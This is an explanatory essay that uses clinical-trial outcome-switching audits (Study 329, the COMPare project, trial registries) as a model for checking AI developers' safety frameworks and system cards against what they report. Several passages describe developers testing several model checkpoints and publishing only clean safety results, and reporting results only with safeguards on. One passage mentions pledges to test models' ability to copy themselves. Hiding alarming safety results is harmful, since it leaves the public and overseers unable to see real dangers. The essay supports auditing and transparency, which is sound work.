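# Outcome-switching audits in clinical trials as a model for checking AI safety disclosures

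## What outcome switching is, and what AI developers publish about safety

Outcome switching happens when researchers report different outcomes from the ones they chose before a clinical trial began, without telling readers. An outcome is anything a trial measures to judge a treatment, such as a score on a depression scale or the number of deaths within a year. Switching can make a trial that failed by its own standard look like a success to doctors. Medical researchers detect it by comparing the original plan with the published paper and listing the differences. Companies that build advanced AI systems now also publish plans for safety testing and, later, results, so the same comparison is possible for them, at least in principle.

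### Study 329

Probably the most notorious case is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) in adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, later GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran it at 12 psychiatric centres in North America and recruited patients from 1994 to 1997. The trial randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression, 93 to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which treatment.

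Before Study 329 began, the company wrote a protocol, the full written plan of a study. A protocol normally separates the primary outcomes, the one or two measures used to judge whether the trial succeeded, from the secondary outcomes, which add supporting detail. Study 329 had two primary and six secondary outcomes. Both primary outcomes came from the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, with higher scores for worse depression. One was the average fall in score over eight weeks. The other was the share of patients who "responded", meaning that their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The planners also specified that a 4-point difference between drug and placebo would matter to a patient.

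Paroxetine did not do significantly better than placebo on either primary outcome. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), a reanalysis of the trial's data, found that scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, a 1.6-point advantage for paroxetine over placebo. The P value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if neither drug had any effect beyond placebo, was 0.20. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant only if the P value is below 0.05. Response rates were 67%, 59% and 55% respectively, with a P value of 0.27. None of the six secondary outcomes showed a statistically significant difference between the drugs and placebo either.

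*Efficacy of paroxetine in the treatment of adolescent major depression* (2001), by the Brown University psychiatrist Martin Keller and his colleagues, named the trial's two primary outcomes correctly. But in the abstract, Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine beat placebo on four other measures: a final Hamilton score of 8 or below, the Hamilton question about depressed mood, the depressed-mood item in a separate psychiatric interview, and one of the two best ratings on a clinician's overall impression. They concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents. These four were the only measures they reported as significant, and none of them appears in the protocol or its amendments. The first is the planned response outcome with one of its two ways of counting as a responder removed.

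GSK's internal report on the trial attributes the four measures to an "analysis plan" that staff drew up about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. If so, the results did not guide the choice, although it was made late. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never received it. GSK also maintained that the 2001 paper reflected the honest views of its authors. But a writer in Times Higher Education reported that the company had concluded in 1998 that the trial gave no evidence that paroxetine worked in minors.

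The reanalysis was part of the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials initiative, which asks the owners of unpublished or misreported trials to correct the record and encourages outside teams to do so if the owners decline. Le Noury and colleagues followed the original protocol and left out the four extra measures. Their figures on whether the drug worked matched those in the company's own report. The two sides disagreed only about which outcomes counted, so checking only the arithmetic would not have revealed a problem.

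The reanalysis by Le Noury and colleagues found more harms than Keller and colleagues had reported. Keller and colleagues counted 5 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, against 1 on placebo. The reanalysis found 11 against 2. The counts differed partly because the company's coding system filed suicidal events under "emotional lability", and partly because of events in the weeks when patients were tapering off the drug. For side effects in general, Keller and colleagues listed only those that affected at least 5% of patients, and their total for paroxetine was 265, compared with 481 in the reanalysis. Le Noury and colleagues coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, but they acknowledged that other reasonable coding choices would change the suicide figures, and two of them had done expert work for lawyers in litigation over the drug. The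 protocol did not specify a coding dictionary, so the company could decide afterwards how to classify harms without departing from the protocol.

*Sharing Individual Participant Data* reports that New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 over the suppression and misreporting of its paediatric trials. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a wider set of charges, including illegal promotion of the drug for adolescents. The journal attached its first warning to the paper on 30 September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). That was 24 years after publication and shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge has since dismissed the suit (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

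### Why registries exist

A reader of the 2001 paper could not have spotted the switch, because the protocol was in the company's files. Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield (2008) wrote in *Clinical trials and drug promotion* that only internal company documents could reveal the selective reporting. They had such documents because of litigation, which is an expensive way to check a study's planned outcomes.

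A trial registry is a public, time-stamped list of studies and their planned outcomes. It keeps earlier versions of each entry, so nobody can quietly rewrite a plan once the results are in. An entry is much shorter than the study's protocol, but anyone can read it. Masters, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *MedEdTrials*, give two reasons why medicine needed registries: outcome switching and publication bias. Publication bias is the tendency for studies with positive results to get published more easily than studies that found nothing. If a company registers ten trials and publishes four, the registry still has a record of the other six. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory, and many medical journals reject papers that lack a registration number.

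Registration has gaps. Science News' *Many drug trials never see publication* reports a researcher's complaint that the new law required neither safety data nor the reporting of all results. Some researchers register their trials well after starting them, and an entry can be too vague to reveal outcome switching. ClinicalTrials.gov, the large US registry, recommends five elements for a fully defined outcome. *Evidence that multiplicity in outcome definitions could introduce selective outcome reporting*, by Fusco, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, lists them as domain, measure, metric, method of aggregation and time. In Study 329 the domain was depression, the measure was the Hamilton scale, the metric was change from the starting score, the aggregation was the group average and the time was eight weeks. If the company had promised only to measure "depression", all four of the extra measures would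 have fit that description.

A pre-specified outcome is a measure that the researchers named, with its metric and time point, before the study began. Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome later, but CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials, requires them to declare and explain any change in the published report. COMPare, a University of Oxford project that checked trial reports against their plans, therefore treats a trial as correctly reported if the researchers declared the change, according to its *FAQ*. A declared change is a departure from the plan that the report states and explains. A silent change is one that the report doesn't mention, and an omission is a planned test or result that is missing. Silent changes and omissions remain common in some fields. *Selective outcome reporting in trials of behavioural health interventions* (2024) found discrepancies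 in 90% of 29 trials.

### The arithmetic of picking results afterwards

When a drug does nothing, a test at the 5% level will still come out "significant" one time in twenty. That is what the 5% means. Now suppose researchers test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes. Each has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing, and the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. So the chance of at least one false positive is

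1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64%. If the researchers choose which outcome to headline after they have seen the results, they have nearly a two in three chance of something to announce. Readers who see only the winning outcome will think that the chance of a fluke was one in twenty.

Statisticians can correct for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each outcome must then meet a threshold of 0.25%, and the chance of any false positive drops to just under 5%. But a reader can make this correction only if she knows how many tests were run, and she needs a plan published in advance to know that.

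Outcomes in real trials are rarely independent, so the 64% is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular trial. In Study 329, the company's report covered 28 variables, each with two drugs compared against placebo in two versions of the data, for a total of 112 comparisons. For paroxetine against placebo in one version, chance alone would yield 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 false positives on average, whether or not the outcomes are related. Four results were significant, more than that average, but related outcomes tend to reach significance together, and two of the four came from the same question about low mood, asked in two different interviews. This does not prove that all four were flukes, but four significant results out of 28 are much weaker evidence than four out of four. Keller and colleagues made no correction for the number of tests.

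With safety tests the temptation runs the other way, since the tester would usually prefer to find nothing. Say that a company runs ten independent tests for dangerous behaviour on a new product, and each has a 20% chance of an alarming result. The chance that at least one is alarming is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

or 89%, and on average two of the ten will be. If the company prints only the clean tests, the public sees about eight reassuring results and no warnings. About one time in nine the company really did get ten clean results, and that report looks equally spotless. The discarded results are also more worrying here than in the drug example. There, the outcome that the authors picked out was probably noise, whereas an alarm that a safety team drops may well be a real danger.

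### What AI developers publish

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to behave dangerously. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. Others are uplift studies, which compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. Developers most often test whether a model can help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or automate AI research.

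AI developers set out what they promise to test mainly in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of capability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed in September of that year. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had written one by December 2025.

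Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are the results at which a safeguard or restriction applies. OpenAI, for instance, sets one threshold at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, but someone still has to decide which test score would show this. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable levels of risk. Developers still write their own frameworks, and all twelve companies included arrangements for revising theirs.

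The results appear in a system card, or model card, which is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found little consistency in what these reports contain, and complained that many lack basic information on how the developer ran its tests and how the results led to its conclusions. This is partly because in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under severe time pressure from commercial schedules. Developers also keep some information secret, sometimes for good reason, since full details of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, a problem that medical trials seldom have. For those cases, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the details to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report.

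The same paper gives a good example of why developers need to explain changes to their tests. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The new version is probably better, but its scores are not comparable with scores on the original, so outsiders need to know exactly what OpenAI changed.

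A drug usually stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy, but an AI developer may test one version of a model and release another. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports to identify the exact version tested. Otherwise, a developer could test several and publish only the best result. If a test gives an alarming result 80% of the time, the probability of at least one clean result in five independent tries is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on ordinary performance benchmarks, but they raise the same practice in safety testing only as a future possibility. They also list a present problem, which is that some reports give results only for models with safeguards switched on. This can make a model look less dangerous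 than it would be once users find a way around the safeguards.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial protocol | The company or researchers running the trial | An ethics board, before the trial starts |
| Registry entry | The same people | The registry dates it and keeps old versions; journals ask for its number |
| Trial report | The trial's authors | Journal editors and peer reviewers |
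| Safety framework | The AI developer | The developer's own staff or board; some developers also plan to involve outsiders |
| System card | The AI developer | In-house teams and sometimes outside evaluators before release; any reader afterwards |

McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT and the advance registration of studies as precedents for their checklist of what a system card should contain. A card could satisfy every item on that checklist and still leave out a test that the developer had promised a year earlier. To find the omission, a reader has to compare the card with the developer's promises. An evaluation commitment is a dated public statement that a developer will run, or publish, a given safety test, and safety frameworks are the obvious place to look for these commitments. The question is whether readers can use them to check a system card, as they would use a registry entry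 to check a trial report.

The comparison with clinical trials is open to doubt. A registry entry covers one study, and a body independent of the researchers holds it. A developer's safety framework covers every model the company builds while the policy lasts, is hosted on the company's own website, and may name a danger without naming a test for it. The COMPare auditors also treat a trial as having no pre-specified outcomes if it had no protocol or registry entry before it began. Under the same rule, an audit of AI developers would find no discrepancies at a company that made no specific commitments, and the most at the companies that made the most detailed ones.

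## How audits of clinical trials are done and what they found

An auditor who compares a plan with a report has to decide which document counts as the plan, how closely the two must match, and what to do when the plan is vague. The Oxford project COMPare is the most useful example because its team published its working for every trial it checked and wrote to the journal whenever a report didn't match the plan. Ben Goldacre, a doctor and author, led the project with two other senior academics. Five medical students did most of the coding for free, according to COMPare's FAQ.

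### COMPare's procedure

The *COMPare* team (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) audited every randomised trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, so the auditors could hold them to a standard that the journals had apparently accepted. The team could handle about six weeks of trials, which came to 67, roughly the size of a typical earlier audit. Including every trial also meant that the auditors could not pick out the ones that looked suspicious.

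For each trial, one researcher collected the paper, its appendices, the registry entry and any protocol. The auditors wanted the list of outcomes from before the trial began, so they looked first for a protocol dated before the start. They accepted a later protocol only if it came with a log of changes that let them work out the original outcomes. If they found neither, they used the last version of the registry entry from before the start. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public pre-trial protocol, so the registry was the best available source for the other 38.

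Auditors seem to find many more discrepancies when they check a trial's original registry entry instead of its current one. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 audits that had compared registries with published papers. In six of them, the auditors used the outcome registered before patients were enrolled, and they found a discrepancy in the primary outcome in a median of 41% of trials. In 18 others, the auditors used the registry entry as it stood on the day they searched, and the median was 26%. The audits covered different trials, so some of the gap may have other causes. But Jones and colleagues suspect that researchers often edit the registry afterwards to match the paper, which would hide the discrepancy from an auditor who checks only the current entry.

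COMPare's researchers next listed every planned outcome on a sheet and looked for each one in the full paper and its appendices. They noted whether the authors had reported each outcome, whether a primary outcome had become secondary or the reverse, and whether the paper contained new outcomes without declaring them as new. They matched outcomes by meaning, so different wording did not count as a discrepancy. They treated each time point as a separate outcome, because a treatment can look better at one time than at another.

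ASTRAL-1, a trial in NEJM of a two-drug combination for hepatitis C, shows how much detail an audit involves. Its researchers had registered two primary outcomes, but the paper reported one of them, how often side effects made patients stop treatment, as a secondary outcome. They had also planned to report how many patients were clear of the virus four weeks after treatment ended. The paper gave a result for "week 4", but this was the fourth week of the twelve-week treatment. NEJM's editors confused the two dates and later told journalists that COMPare had overlooked the result. A hurried auditor could easily have made the same mistake.

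A second researcher checked each sheet. One of the three senior academics then repeated the whole extraction from the original documents, in meetings several times a week that typically lasted two hours or more. If an outcome still seemed missing, the team searched the paper for key terms and went through every results table before calling it unreported.

The auditors accepted declared changes without judging the reasons for them, and they did not count outcomes that a paper said would appear in a later publication. Researchers who dropped half of their planned outcomes could get full marks by disclosing this in a short paragraph and giving a reason. COMPare measured whether researchers were open about their changes, so a perfect score is no evidence that the changes were wise.

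For each trial with an undeclared discrepancy, the team sent the journal a letter for publication. They used a template to keep the letters comparable, and they had to work fast because *The Lancet* accepts letters about a paper for only two weeks. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues reproduce their first letter to NEJM in a blog post about the journal. In it, they pointed out that a paper on a trial of nicotinamide for preventing skin cancer reported only four of the ten secondary outcomes in the registry. The letters did not comment on the authors' motives or on whether patients might come to harm, because the team thought an editor would find it harder to reject a plain statement of fact.

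COMPare put its coding sheets online, so anyone could dispute its decisions about outcomes. According to its *Methods* page, the team immediately posted the sheets for trials with perfect reporting. It held the others back until the journal had decided about COMPare's letter or four weeks had passed, so that no editor could reject a letter on the grounds that its contents were already public.

COMPare had its own protocol, so its rule on outcome changes applied to it too. It planned four primary outcomes: the share of planned outcomes that trialists reported, the share of reported outcomes that were new and undeclared, the share of letters published in print, and the delay before publication. At the end it added two more and declared them in its paper, which its rule counts as correct reporting. One was the number of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome, for comparison with earlier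 audits. The other was the number of trials with a public pre-trial protocol, added because some editors had called protocols more reliable than registries.

A strict auditor could fault Goldacre and colleagues' own audit for an undeclared change. They planned to count letters published in print, but their main figure, 23 of 58 letters (40%), includes some that appeared only online. Counting print alone gives 18 of 58 (31%). They make it clear which journals published online, so readers can work this out, but they do not list it among their changes. If people who spent months enforcing the rule against undeclared changes can break it by mistake, a discrepancy is weak evidence of bad faith.

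### What COMPare found

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that called for a letter. The results varied a good deal between journals:

| | NEJM | *Lancet* | *JAMA* | *Annals* | *BMJ* | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 22 | 24 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 67 |
| Public pre-trial protocol | 19 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Primary outcomes correctly reported | 96% | 71% | 82% | 44% | 25% | 76% |
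| Secondary outcomes correctly reported | 47% | 65% | 70% | 31% | 72% | 55% |
| Undeclared new outcomes per trial | 2.9 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| Letters sent | 20 | 20 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 58 |
| Letters published | 0 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 23 |

The *BMJ* and *Annals* columns cover too few trials for their percentages to mean much. The *BMJ*'s 25%, for example, is one primary outcome out of four. NEJM's figures are more reliable. Its papers reported nearly every primary outcome correctly but fewer than half of the 404 planned secondary outcomes.

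Across all five journals, trialists had planned 97 primary outcomes. They reported 74 correctly, moved four to a different status and left out 19. Of 818 planned secondary outcomes, they reported 450 correctly. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, and declared only about one in seven of all the new outcomes. Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response* (2016), an interview with Goldacre, includes some of the coders' favourite examples. In a kidney cancer trial in NEJM that compared cabozantinib with everolimus, the trialists reported four of ten planned outcomes and declared two of the six omissions. The missing results included patients' anxiety and depression at six months.

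Goldacre and colleagues say that 13 trials (19%) had at least one "unreported" primary outcome, but their figures for individual journals only add up if this includes outcomes that were reported but no longer as primary. Four of the 13 trials were in *Annals*, for instance, although only two primary outcomes there were missing altogether. The 19% is therefore best read as the share of trials that either left out a planned primary outcome or no longer presented it as primary.

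Goldacre and colleagues identified 756 discrepancies, made up of 23 primary outcomes, 368 secondary outcomes and 365 undeclared additions. They know of two that they got wrong, an error rate of 0.26%. In both cases they had coded an outcome as missing when it appeared in the running text under a different name. Two errors is impressive, given that trialists and editors had every reason to look for more. However, the rate covers only false alarms. Nobody had a motive to report switches that the auditors had missed, and the auditors themselves found further misreporting in one NEJM trial after the deadline for letters had passed.

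Each trial took between one and seven hours to assess, or 67 to 469 hours for the whole sample, not counting correspondence with editors. The team had hoped to continue after the six weeks, but stopped because of the workload and because journals were rejecting most of its letters. Goldacre and colleagues point out that journals could do the same check with less work, because an editor who spots an apparent discrepancy can ask the authors about it before publication, whereas an outsider has to be almost certain before accusing anyone in public.

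### The dispute with the journals

*NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average wait of 150 days. *Annals* and the *BMJ* put all of theirs online immediately, and *Annals* later printed two. Only one of the 58 trials, a study of computerised therapy, had its outcomes formally corrected, by the *BMJ*.

The editors of *Annals* gave the fullest defence, in an unsigned letter. In *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?*, Goldacre (2016) goes through it line by line. The editors complained that COMPare's standard was the initial registry data, which they called "outdated, vague or erroneous", and said that they relied mainly on protocols. COMPare answered that it also preferred protocols and used the registry only when it had no protocol from before the trial. None of the five *Annals* trials had a public pre-trial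 protocol. One paper promised its protocol on request, but when the team asked, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

The editors were right that registry entries are often vague. In 18 of the audits that Jones and colleagues reviewed, a median of 15% of entries had an undefined or unclear primary outcome (range 4% to 48%). But their objection that entries are outdated is a poor one, because auditors need the old entry to see what the researchers planned at the outset. A protocol is a better source only if the auditor can see it. *Annals* corrected the statement about the Gilead trial. In April 2016, according to COMPare, it also began to require all trial authors to provide a protocol with dated amendments, which it planned to publish with the paper. Its editors told journalists that they had planned this before COMPare raised the matter.

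One disputed trial supports both sides. Its researchers studied moderate drinking in people with type 2 diabetes and registered "glycaemic control" (control of blood sugar) as a primary outcome without saying how they would measure it. The auditors took this to mean HbA1c, a common blood test for average sugar levels over recent months. The paper listed HbA1c as a secondary outcome, with no significant effect. Its primary outcomes included fasting blood sugar and an index of insulin resistance, both with significant effects. The editors said the researchers had merely defined glycaemic control differently. COMPare replied that HbA1c was the more credible interpretation.

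The editors had a point here, because fasting blood sugar is also a reasonable measure of blood sugar control and nothing in the registry excluded it, so COMPare's coding was a judgment. But this is a bad case for the editors to rely on, because the vague entry let the authors choose among several measures, and the ones they made primary were significant while HbA1c was not. They may have chosen for good scientific reasons, but readers had no way to tell. COMPare proposed that authors state in the paper when its outcomes were poorly specified in advance, which would take one sentence.

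The editors also argued that researchers change their plans for good reasons, such as advice from an ethics board, better statistical methods or trouble collecting data, and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". The first point is undisputed. *Changes to trial protocol*, guidance from the EQUATOR Network, which runs CONSORT, gives the example of trials that each raised their target from 200 to 303 patients after new evidence emerged about the size of difference worth detecting. But COMPare accepted any change that the authors declared, so the *Annals* editors were criticising a position it did not hold. A trialist who commented below the Retraction Watch interview made a similar mistake when he argued that researchers who spend seven years on a trial will naturally find things they did not expect and should publish them. Researchers should publish such findings, but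 they should also say that the findings were unplanned.

Plans published after a trial starts but well before its results are harder to judge. MacPherson and colleagues tested acupuncture and the Alexander technique, which teaches posture and movement, for neck pain. They had registered pain at 3, 6 and 12 months as the primary outcome. Their protocol, published more than a year after the trial started and two years before the results, listed only pain at 12 months, as did the paper. COMPare coded this as incorrect, which the *Annals* editors thought unreasonable. COMPare's rule of counting only plans made before the trial starts is easy to apply, since a trial has one start date. But a protocol published two years before the results still gives some protection against choosing outcomes to suit them, though less than a plan made before the first patient enrolled. An auditor could record such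 a protocol as a late specification instead of treating it as if it didn't exist.

Another objection is that many discrepancies are too small to matter. In four replies about different trials, three NEJM editors used identical wording to say that they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies" that needed correcting. COMPare answered that CONSORT does not exempt small discrepancies, and that tolerating harmless switching makes it easier to hide switching meant to mislead. The editors have a point, because the 87% figure counts a trial missing its main result the same as one missing a minor measurement, and COMPare never tested whether the switches it found had changed any trial's conclusions. But the editors decided in private which discrepancies mattered, and readers who did not know that anything had changed could not disagree. An audit could answer the editors by grading its findings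 by severity, with a missing primary outcome as the most serious, and still publish the full list.

The remaining objections were weaker. *NEJM* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, but papers reported an average of 5.4 unplanned ones, and COMPare gave full credit for results in an online appendix. *NEJM*'s deputy editor wrote that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and registry. That is true, but the comparison can take up to seven hours. *JAMA* complained that the letters were repetitive and contained only numbers. The team removed the repetition and named each outcome in every later letter, but *JAMA* published none of those either.

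NEJM took the most consistent position, stating that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". A journal is free to take that position, but NEJM was on the public list of endorsing journals at the time, and readers of the list would have expected its editors to enforce the standard. Goldacre and colleagues suggested that CONSORT distinguish journals that endorse the guidelines in spirit from those that enforce them.

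### How the trialists responded

Twenty teams of trialists replied to the 23 published letters, 16 of which appeared in *The Lancet*. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in a companion paper also called *COMPare*, sorted the replies into themes and found that nearly all contained statements that were wrong or conflicted with CONSORT. The auditors were judging replies to their own criticism, so individual cases are worth examining.

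Several of the trial teams' claims can be checked against their papers. One team told *The Lancet* that its paper had made clear that physician-diagnosed pneumonia was not a primary outcome, but the auditors found that the paper called it the "co-primary outcome". The same team said its paper had announced a later publication on costs and quality of life, but the auditors found no such announcement. Another team said the word limit had kept it from fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, although its paper included 16 unplanned outcomes.

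Other replies raise real questions of method. The researchers behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for high blood pressure that resists treatment, said that they had fixed all their outcomes before anyone unblinded the data to learn which patients had taken which drug. COMPare replied that under CONSORT, changes count from the start of the trial, not from the unblinding. COMPare read the rule correctly, but if the blinding held, the researchers could not have picked outcomes because the drug did well on them, so such a change is much less worrying than one made with the results in hand. However, the auditors found one set of outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2015, another in July, and a protocol from June that matched neither, so outsiders could not tell which of the three was the plan.

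Researchers who published a trial in the *BMJ* objected that COMPare's counting exaggerated the problem. They had measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years and reported all the results, but COMPare recorded 21 undeclared new outcomes because they had not specified the time points in advance. COMPare was right to flag the missing time points, and other auditors do the same. *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting*, an audit of the same five journals for the second half of 2013, gives the example of a blood sugar result planned for one month but reported at two, which it would count as a changed outcome. However, if auditors count every time point separately, one gap in a registry entry can add 21 outcomes to the total. The average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial therefore depends partly on how auditors count time points, but the share of trials with a discrepancy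 does not.

Eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, most of them with caveats. Goldacre and colleagues counted these out of all 58 misreported trials, which is a little harsh because 35 of the letters were never published, so those teams had no published criticism to answer. Eight of the 20 teams that replied is a fairer measure. One *BMJ* team first said that its departure from the registry was not "a hanging offence", but accepted a few weeks later that it had "failed to be entirely transparent". Three teams apologised for not updating the registry to match the paper, although doing so would have hidden the switch.

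Goldacre and colleagues don't claim to know why researchers responded as they did. Some may not have understood the rules, and some may have been protecting their reputations. Others may have had little wish to understand the rules because they expected the argument to end after one exchange of letters. It usually did, as the journals printed only two of COMPare's follow-up letters.

### Other audits

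COMPare's findings are in line with those of other auditors, who have mostly looked only at primary outcomes. Across the 27 audits reviewed by Jones and colleagues, the median share of trials with a discrepancy in the primary outcome was 31%. The middle half of the audits fell between 17% and 45%, with a low of 0 of 66 trials and a high of 1 of 1. Goldacre and colleagues cited their own lower figure, 19%, in reply to editors who thought their method too strict. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the 19% covers planned primary outcomes that were omitted or no longer reported as primary, while many of the earlier auditors also counted new primary outcomes and changes in timing.

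In one of the better audits in the review, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 147 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology against the outcomes registered in advance. According to Jones and colleagues, 22 of the papers (15%) had a new primary outcome and 15 (10%) left out a registered one. Mathieu and colleagues found no difference between general and specialist journals. Nine audits tested whether discrepancies were related to industry funding. Eight found no significant relationship, and in the ninth, industry-funded trials had fewer discrepancies.

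How auditors assemble their sample also affects the result. Those who started from published papers and looked for the registry entries found discrepancies in a median of 32% of trials, while those who started from the registry and looked for papers found 18%. Jones and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or high in 22 of the 27 audits and declined to pool the results. So 31% is a reasonable summary of what auditors have reported, but not an estimate of how often trialists switch outcomes in general.

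Later audits have produced similar numbers. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* covers 559 randomly selected trials, of which 389 had a clear primary outcome that researchers had registered in time. In 130 of these (33%), the primary outcome had changed by publication. Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, found switched primary outcomes in 23 of 101 trials, and none of the 23 papers mentioned the change. Their 23% is probably too low. They correctly used the original registry entry, but researchers had registered 49 of the trials after the start date, and some may already have changed their plans by then.

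### Vague registrations

When a registry entry was vague, COMPare gave authors the benefit of the doubt, as when it read "glycaemic control" as HbA1c. Pellat and colleagues instead put a trial in a separate category, "imprecise outcome registration", if its registered outcome differed from the published one only in being less precise, and did not count it as a switch. For example, registering "survival" and reporting survival at three years would be imprecise, whereas changing from three years to five would be a switch. Only three of their 101 trials were imprecise. Twelve more had no clear primary outcome in the paper, so the auditors could not test them either.

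Putting trials that cannot be checked in a separate category is better than guessing, because a guess could wrongly accuse researchers of switching outcomes or confirm a match without evidence. Auditors also have to report this category, or vague plans will make the results look better than they should. In the sample of 559 trials, four had no registration, 92 were registered after the trial ended, and 74 had a missing or unclear primary outcome in the registry. These 170 trials, 30% of the total, could not be checked for switching. The auditors found switching in 130 of the other 389, or 33%. Dividing by all 559 would have given 23%, because the trials that could not be checked would have counted as not switching.

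In some fields, auditors can check very few trials for outcome switching. *Transparency of Outcome Reporting and Trial Registration of Randomized Controlled Trials* audited 70 trials in the *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology*. Researchers had registered 39 of them, but only two registrations were adequate by the auditors' standard. One of those two papers matched its registration and the other did not. Two trials are too few to estimate a switching rate, but the audit did show that outsiders could not check the other 68.

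### Do switches favour significant results?

Some auditors went further than COMPare by checking whether a switch made the trial look more successful. Pellat and colleagues counted a switch as favourable if the trial's researchers added a significant primary outcome on whether the treatment worked, or dropped or demoted one that was not significant. They reversed the test for side effects, so a new safety outcome with no significant difference also counted as favourable. They could judge 16 of the 23 switches, and six of the 16 (38%) were favourable. Jones and colleagues found eight audits on this question, in which the median share of favourable switches was 50%.

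These figures suggest, but don't prove, that researchers switch outcomes to get better results. Among the switches they could judge, Pellat and colleagues grouped those that made the treatment look worse with those that made no difference. To show bias, an auditor would need to compare favourable switches with unfavourable ones, so 38% could be consistent with a strong tilt towards favourable switches or with none. A median of 50% is harder to dismiss, but it has the same problem.

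Audits probably undercount switches that hide bad results. Pellat and colleagues could not judge seven of the 23 switches they found, because a paper that drops an outcome often gives no result for it, and Jones and colleagues report that some audits could not judge as many as half. An author who wanted to hide a bad result would leave it out, and an auditor with only the plan and the paper can show that the result is missing but not what it was.

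## Listing what a developer promised to test

COMPare's auditors began each check by copying a trial's planned outcomes onto a sheet. Nobody publishes such a sheet for an AI developer, so an auditor has to compile one from safety frameworks, pledges to governments, roadmaps and blog posts. The auditor can judge each source by whether it is dated before the results, specific, complete, archived and binding, as a useful trial registry is. A specific promise about an AI test gives the measure, the metric, the threshold, the model version and the time of testing. A binding promise obliges the developer at least to explain any departure from it.

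It is harder to tell whether a commitment came before the results in AI than in medicine, because developers test their models repeatedly during training and outsiders seldom know when the testing began. A company that revises its thresholds in May may already have seen early results for a model it releases in June. Usually the best an outsider can do is count a commitment as made in advance if it is older than the model's release. This rule is looser than COMPare's, and it will miss some changes companies made after seeing results.

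### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models before release, do safety research and set up "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* looked at the results a year later. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies, thought that most were technically meeting most of the pledges, often weakly. The pledges named one specific ability to test for, a model's ability to copy itself, but Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

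An auditor could code that as an omission, because the pledge named the ability. The bug bounty pledge would be much harder to audit because, according to Stein-Perlman, it was so vague that a company could exclude many kinds of model flaw from its programme and still arguably comply.

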